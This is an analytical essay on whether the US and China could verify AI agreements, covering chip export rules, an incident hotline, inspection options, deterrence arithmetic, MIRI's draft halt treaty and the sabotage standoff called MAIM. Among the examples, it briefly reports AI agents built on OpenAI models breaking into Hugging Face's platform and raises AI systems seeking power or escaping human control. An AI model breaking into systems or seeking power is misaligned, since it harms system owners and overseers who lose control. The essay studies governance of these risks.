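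Three days before his speech, his Commerce Department had tightened control over the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent chips. An interim rule of 16 November requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries to identify their end users. It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries where the department sees a higher risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule took effect immediately, according to the Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

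Washington can make the operators of foreign data centres answer these questions because they need American chips. The United States would be very unlikely to give Beijing a list of an American data centre's customers on the same terms. So although the rule is good evidence of the scrutiny Washington thinks useful, it doesn't indicate how much Washington would accept.

Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule. On 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead with it. The summit still took place two days later, which suggests that the two leaders can separate the chip dispute from the rest of the relationship, at least briefly.

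Trump told reporters after the trip that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would be content to sell it none, although he added that the Chinese would then make their own. He also said he would stop American companies from building data centres abroad, according to KJZZ. If he did, fewer American chips would sit in third countries, and future verification would come closer to involving only sites in the United States and China.

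Congress is more eager than the president to restrict chips. Members of both parties have campaigned to put chip controls into the annual defence bill. One of the measures, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding chip restrictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

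Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections and will take control in January. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. But her party also criticised the September summit and warned against loosening restrictions on chip sales to China. Members who want to slow AI down at home and members who want to keep China behind may vote together on many bills but disagree about whether to allow Chinese inspectors into sites in the United States.

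A formal treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56 seats, so even if all of them approved, 11 Republicans would have to join them. An agreement that the president made on his own authority would avoid that vote, but a successor could drop it.

Denying China chips also works partly against verifying how it uses the chips it has. Each H200 that China does not get is one fewer for inspectors to track, but it also pushes China towards Huawei's chips, which Americans are less able to trace. A complete ban would weaken China for some years, but it would make verification harder for much longer.

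### Outsiders in American laboratories

Americans have become more willing to let outsiders examine AI companies, but these outsiders do not work for a rival power. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor at each company. The Associated Press fairly described this as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), because the accord is voluntary and no law obliges the companies to follow it.

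Earlier that month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI laboratories, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for the others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could become a useful model for resident inspectors. Such arrangements would have to settle which systems outsiders may see and what they may repeat afterwards. A company can usually sue an evaluator from a friendly organisation who leaks, but it would have no such protection against a Chinese intelligence officer, and an American auditor's assurance would not satisfy Beijing. Embedded evaluators also examine models and safety practices, whereas inspectors under a chip treaty would need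 to count hardware.

Compulsory rules may follow. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand safety incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that also plans to investigate the causes of AI failures.

Domestic reporting matters to the one channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to create, because a government cannot warn its rival about an accident that its own companies have kept quiet. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need a system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and assign technical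 staff to the job.

He gave the example of an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country, as agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested a threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks, and said that both leaders should quickly hear about anything involving the control of nuclear weapons.

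A working channel would also give each country a little evidence about how far to trust it, for example if an AI agent from one country damaged a hospital in the other and no warning came. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

### From a hotline to a foreign off switch

The table lists forms of scrutiny roughly from least to most intrusive. "Accepted" means both governments have accepted it in writing, "discussed" means at least one says they have raised it, and "untested" means neither has publicly given the other an answer. The last column is inferred from the evidence above and the two countries' past treaties.

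| Form of scrutiny | Washington | Beijing | Likely answer if asked now (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Accepted | Accepted | Yes, with each side deciding what to report |
| Exchange of testing practice | Discussed | Discussed, according to Bessent | General methods, but few results |
| Declarations of chips and sites | Untested | Untested | Perhaps rough totals for large civilian sites |
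| Satellites | Untested as a treaty right | Untested as a treaty right | Yes, since neither can prevent it |
| Remote sensors and location reports | Untested at home; required of some foreign buyers | Untested under a treaty; suspicious of tracking in American chips | No, unless both sides can examine the equipment |
| Visits to declared sites | Untested; "globalist regulation" refused | Untested | At most a trial at a few civilian halls |
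| Challenge inspections | Untested | Untested | No |
| Foreign control of chips | Untested | Untested under a treaty; objected to alleged back doors | No |

The table contains few outright refusals, mainly because neither government has publicly asked the other for anything difficult. This leaves more room for agreement than a list of refusals would, but it does not show that either government is willing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of September may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that cooperation is harder because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. His judgment fits what happened in November, when the new commitments were oral and the new rules were aimed at China.

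Declarations would be the first real step beyond talks. They need no foreign visitors and little new technology, and each side could begin with sites the other has already seen from space. But Beijing has a recent reason to hesitate. On 19 November, Representative Brian Mast, a critic of the sales, released licensing records that named Tencent and Alibaba. A Chinese official might reasonably worry that a confidential list of data centres would also become public once Washington had it. China's government controls its own leaks better, so Beijing would take the greater risk.

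Satellites could be more useful if each side promised not to disguise its data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union promised in 1972 not to interfere with the satellites used to monitor their missiles. Both might agree to this without giving up much. The promise would help least with hidden sites, because a state willing to break the main rule would break this one too.

Sensors would be the hardest measure to accept, because they put a rival's equipment, or equipment the rival must trust, inside the building. Beijing's complaint about the H20 chip concerned hidden functions under American control. A documented device that Chinese engineers had helped design and had taken apart would address much of that complaint. Washington would have to accept the same device beside chips that run its own companies' best models. The American debate has hardly touched this, and the bills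 in Congress deal with locating chips sold to foreigners.

Visits have one recent precedent, in a third country. In 2025, US Commerce Department agents and Singapore's police checked Megaspeed's premises together, according to The Korea Times. Both governments wanted to investigate the company. China might find joint teams like this less humiliating than foreign inspectors acting alone. But accepting them would be a much bigger concession for China than it was for Singapore, which is not competing with the United States for the lead in AI and was not itself under suspicion.

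Washington and Beijing seem unwilling to accept challenge inspections for now. Both accepted them for chemical weapons only with reservations, and AI is far more valuable to both than chemical weapons were in 1993.

Even the Chip Security Act excludes an off switch in foreign hands. The accusation against Nvidia suggests that Beijing would see an offer of American chips with a disclosed off switch as proof that its suspicions were right.

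Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and could then explain what they mean by joint guardrails. If the guardrails included a number, such as a ceiling on the size of a training run, officials would have to discuss how to check compliance, but they could put that discussion off again if the guardrails were only a general promise to keep humans in control.

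## Can verification carry an agreement, or only support one?

If Washington and Beijing ever agree on a numerical limit, such as a ceiling on training runs, each will need a reason to believe the other is complying. Some researchers think only inspection can provide that reason, so governments must have inspection methods before they can accept serious limits. Others think states keep agreements because the terms suit them and they fear the response if they cheat. Under a more gradual approach, governments would begin with modest promises and allow more access as trust grows.

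### Inspection before promises

Harack and colleagues start from the premise that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. Suppose two governments would both rather stop at a certain size of model than race past it, but each has to consider that the other might sign and continue in secret. If a government could permanently lose its lead by complying alone, it will keep building, and so will its rival. Promises don't solve this, because a government that planned to cheat would make the same ones. Reliable inspection could, even if neither government came to trust the other more. The 1963 test-ban treaty fits this argument, since it left out underground explosions, which the two sides could not agree how to check.

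MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, takes the argument furthest. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility, so a large cluster that inspectors could not watch would be illegal whatever it was computing. Inspectors would not have to prove intent, because the parties would presume that a developer who exceeded the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

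Sixteen chips are allowed because an illegal training run on so few would be impractically slow. At 40% of peak speed, they would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days but need about five years to reach 10^24. However, if the computing needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds a year, after three years the same chips could match a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in about 67 days.

The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so the parties would interview them, run whistleblower programmes and use their own intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized runs used only methods on an approved list, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

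The research ban, one of the draft's main limits, would be hard to base on verification. A few people can work on a better algorithm without a large building, and Harack and colleagues were pessimistic about whistleblowers in closed states. The ban would therefore depend heavily on promises and espionage. The draft also requires a council to approve challenge inspections by consensus, and the council's initial members would be the United States and China. Read literally, this would let either country block an inspection of itself.

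MIRI's researchers concede that methods for catching secret violations do not prevent open ones. They rely on sanctions against open violations and, if sanctions fail, on action to disrupt the violator's project.

### After detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, thought that negotiators paid too much attention to detection and too little to what would follow it. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He returned to the problem in a better-known article of January 1961, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) quotes at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He also thought that the injured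 state might hesitate to endanger more promising policies by responding to a violation that had already succeeded.

Iklé distinguished responses to a violation that restore the military balance from those that leave the violator worse off than before it cheated. He argued that a government that expects only the balance to be restored may think it has nothing to lose by cheating.

A simple formula shows why. Let *G* be what the cheat gains if nobody notices, and *p* the chance of detection. If exposure merely cancels the gain, the cheat can still expect (1 − *p*) × *G*, which is more than nothing unless detection is certain. To deter it, the injured state must threaten a further penalty *C* large enough that

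*p* × *C* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *G*

With an 80% chance of detection, the penalty has to be only a quarter of the gain, but with a 20% chance it has to be four times the gain. Better verification therefore lets a milder threat work, and milder threats are easier to believe. Punishing a violator is also hard on the injured state. Iklé wrote that it must be ready to spend more on defence and to risk a fiercer arms race.

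The formula applies only if exposure takes the gain away. A state that has already trained a forbidden model and copied the weights keeps almost all of *G* even if it is caught, so the condition becomes *p* × *C* ≥ *G*. At an 80% chance of detection, the penalty has to be 1.25 times the gain, five times as large as before. Catching a run early therefore adds far more to deterrence than slightly raising the chance of catching it after it ends.

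Roberts noted that in the four decades after Iklé wrote, the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own bodies for handling disputes, and sanctions had sometimes worked. But states rarely wanted to punish a violation that did not threaten them. Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's nuclear breach, and East Asian countries took little interest in Iraq's.

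American allies had also come to doubt American evidence, partly because the Reagan administration failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. An accusation about AI training might be even harder to prove to outsiders, because it could depend on a few mismatched hashes or an unusual pattern in a building's power use.

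### Easy treaties are easy to keep

A group of scholars led by Abram and Antonia Chayes found that states generally keep their treaties without much threat of punishment. When states fail to comply, the usual causes are vague treaty wording, lack of means or changed circumstances, so the remedy is to talk, help and share information. In the scholars' view, openness can deter deliberate cheating even without sanctions, because a state that is likely to be caught can expect to gain less from it.

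In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied with a story about school orchestras. A school board member attends concerts in her own district, where budget cuts have reduced orchestra rehearsals by 75%, and in a rival district that has kept supporting music. Both districts' orchestras make about equally few mistakes. She concludes that rehearsals waste money, but her district's orchestras have probably switched to easier music. Governments choose their treaties in much the same way, so a good compliance record may show only that they promised little. Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states behave very differently from how they would have without it.

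A model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% illustrates the role of punishment. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if any violation brings two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. Even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figure depends on the example, but the model suggests that some limits are too deep for any available punishment to protect.

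The early missile agreements were shallow by this measure. The 1972 interim agreement froze launchers for long-range land-based missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. The second agreement, signed in 1979, would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. Governments could check these limits by satellite, but that is little evidence of whether satellites would be enough for limits that required real sacrifices.

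The naval limits of the 1920s required more of governments, which broke them more often. American shipyards converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons, although the treaty allowed 33,000. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. Observers could count battleships in a harbour but could not easily determine their tonnage. The historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about.

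The INF Treaty and START are the best counterexamples because they required deep cuts without formal penalties, although they did have inspectors. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet Union was changing so much that it might have cut its forces anyway. That may be right, but it also lets them discount the cases that fit their theory worst.

The oil tanker case probably comes closest to a fair test of how checking and punishment work together. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Port officials could check a ship's certificate, and ports could detain a ship that lacked one. Detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day.

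The new rule was easier to check and carried a much heavier penalty, so the case cannot show which change mattered more. Still, it suggests choosing a rule that inspectors can check by looking at equipment. For AI, a limit on the cables between groups of chips is closer to the tank rule, while a limit on what the chips compute is closer to the discharge rule.

### Sabotage as the penalty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on a harsher response, sabotage. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, they expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, through anything from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on data centres. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear balance in which neither side can strike first without destroying itself. They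 think it already describes the AI superpowers' position.

MAIM is attractive because it doesn't depend on goodwill or a treaty. Rivals have a strong motive to intervene because a state could lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control of a superintelligence and use it to dominate them. The threat of sabotage also addresses the problem of copied weights, because saboteurs would act before training finished.

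But MAIM depends on information as much as a treaty does. A government has to know which project to sabotage and when, or it may attack a rival for running an ordinary data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and their measures for keeping the standoff stable include being open about data centres, building them far from cities and communicating escalation steps clearly. They call a treaty without verification "toothless" and expect states to break treaties that aren't backed by a threat of force.

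*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out what such a threat requires. States need red lines that others can monitor, and the state making the threat must be both able and willing to act. Security at AI projects has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see the work and sabotage it. That balance would be hard to maintain, because any improvement that protects weights from theft is likely to make sabotage harder too. A training run spread over 20 sites gives saboteurs 20 targets. The paper also raises the questions of whether states could sabotage a project repeatedly and whether governments would develop the means in time.

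*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and some will always be unaware of it. A leader who did not expect sabotage could cross the threshold that triggers it and then treat it as an unprovoked attack, with a risk of nuclear escalation. Better chips and algorithms would also probably make the standoff temporary. If it did last, each state would want AI systems that strongly favoured its own side, which might make those systems more inclined to seek power. The paper does not favour a race instead, and argues that racing raises the risk of escalation too.

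The historical evidence on whether leaders would carry out such a threat is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues show how far fear can push people by recalling that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States attacked neither country, and both built their arsenals. The Stuxnet worm did damage Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. These cases give Beijing and Washington some reason to doubt that the other would bomb a data centre.

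### Small promises first

MIRI's draft treaty includes a staged plan that runs from confidence-building and openness to the full agreement. The early steps require little of governments, which can take them before anyone is willing to accept a halt. These steps let engineers test equipment and officials practice handling false alarms before much depends on the results.

The missile treaties partly support this approach. The superpowers relied on satellites in 1972 and accepted resident monitors in 1987. But the biological weapons convention, also signed in 1972, still has no inspectors. According to Roberts, the United States and Britain had to set up a special process with Russia after revelations about illicit biological weapons work in the former Soviet Union.

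One difference may be that the missile agreements gave the two sides something to check from the start. They could photograph launchers and discuss disputes over the pictures in a permanent commission. The biological convention banned work that looks much like ordinary medicine and gave members no regular way to find out who was doing it. These two cases suggest, but cannot prove, that a first step should include at least one fact that the other side can confirm. A declaration of data centres that satellites can see would meet that test, whereas a promise to develop AI responsibly would not.

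Even on missiles, trust did not grow steadily. US-Soviet relations collapsed after 1979, and intrusive inspection came only with a new Soviet leader. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, observed during the Cold War that détente can turn into confrontation almost overnight, while a solved technical problem stays solved. Early steps should therefore produce results that last even if relations break down, such as tested devices and agreed definitions.

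Gradual progress also has two weaknesses that more time would not fix. First, a perfect record on easy promises is poor evidence about hard ones (the orchestra problem). If China and the United States reported every accident for five years, neither would learn much about whether the other would give up a decisive lead. Second, algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds a year, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years, and the modest cap that was easy to check at the start might no longer restrain anything that matters.

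### Four agreements

How much inspection an agreement needs depends on what a party could gain by cheating and whether others could respond in time. The table applies this to four possible agreements. Its entries are judgments based on the evidence so far, and the 72-day figure comes from the earlier breakout calculation.

| Agreement | What a cheat gains | How fast | What others must detect | Credible response |
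|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Hides an embarrassing accident or a weakness | At once | The accident, often from the damage it does | Publicity; sharing less in return |
| Ban on AI control of nuclear launch | Minutes saved in a crisis | As fast as a software change | Who really decides inside a command system | Copying the violation, which endangers both |
| Cap on training runs at 5 × 10^26 FLOP | A more capable model than its rival may build | 72 days with 200,000 hidden H100s | The hidden chips or their workload, within weeks | Starting a run of its own; trade penalties |
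| Halt to frontier training | Possibly a lead that nobody can reverse | Hours to cross MIRI's limit, but longer to gain from it | Small hidden sites and secret research, in any country | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |

A hotline does not depend on verification. In September Washington and Beijing said they would create a channel for reporting AI incidents, but their published texts include no way to check what either side reports, and the channel's scope is still unclear. Both want to hear about accidents that could hurt them, and a state gains little by withholding a report. The main risk is that officials will decide an incident is too minor or too secret to report.

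A ban on AI control of nuclear launch could also survive without inspection, in this case because each government has its own reasons to fear an accidental launch. Automating in secret also deters nobody, because the rival doesn't know about it. Detecting a violation is close to impossible, since the decisive software sits in the most secret part of the state. Threats to respond in kind add little, because a state that automated its own weapons would increase the danger to itself. The ban would be weakest in a crisis, when a government that expected an attack might value a few saved minutes above everything else.

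Under a cap on training runs, inspection and response can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Suppose one state starts a forbidden run on 200,000 hidden H100s, and inspectors discover it halfway through, on day 36. If the other state has two million declared H100s, it could in principle complete a run of the same size in about a week and finish first. It would need its data, code and engineers ready, and its response would end the cap. But a state that expected this response would have much less reason to cheat. If the two governments mainly fear falling behind, they can therefore accept a cap even though inspectors might miss a small hidden stock for some time.

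Building superintelligence in response to a violation is no use to a government that supports a halt because it thinks the technology could kill everyone. That government has to stop the other side's training run. Between nuclear powers, the ways to do that are dangerous, so threats to use them are hard to make convincing. Of the four agreements, a halt therefore needs the best detection and has the least credible response to a violation.

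Under a halt, inspectors would also have to find small violations, according to MIRI's numbers. A state with 200,000 H100s would cross the 10^24 FLOP limit in about three and a half hours, while one with 1,000 would need 29 days and about 1.2 MW of power, which is easy to hide. At first a violation of this size would achieve little, because developers have already trained models with more computing, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The danger would come from much larger runs or from secret improvements in algorithms.

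A deeper halt could reduce the need for fast detection. MIRI's researchers note that if the parties scrapped existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The researchers chose to let the parties keep their chips so that people could go on using today's AI, which leaves much less warning time.

### When a state can check and still prefers to race

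The argument for verification as the foundation of an agreement is strongest when each government would stop if it knew that the other had stopped. It fails if one of them would rather win than have both stop, because even perfect inspection would not make that government want the treaty.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fully verified halt is worth 50 to a government, winning the race is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. It thinks it has a 70% chance of winning if nothing goes wrong. It also thinks there is a chance *q* that the race ends in a catastrophe, which it values at −200. Racing is then worth

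(1 − *q*) × 70 − *q* × 200 = 70 − 270*q*

The government values the halt at 50 with inspection, so it will prefer the halt to racing only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 7%. Racing is worth 56.5 at a 5% chance, so the government races, but only 43 at 10%, so it signs. The halt would be worth less than 50 without inspection, but better inspection cannot raise its value above that.

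Even a government that took the danger seriously might race. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that officials could tolerate a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. By contrast, they note, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million before the first atomic bomb test. MIRI's researchers believe leaders who understood the danger would agree to a halt, but wrote in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to do so.

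A government that prefers to race would have to change its mind about the danger or about its chances of winning before it agreed to limits. Chip inspectors can tell it little about the danger, but they can tell it how many chips its rival has. If the number is lower than the government expected, racing will look more attractive.
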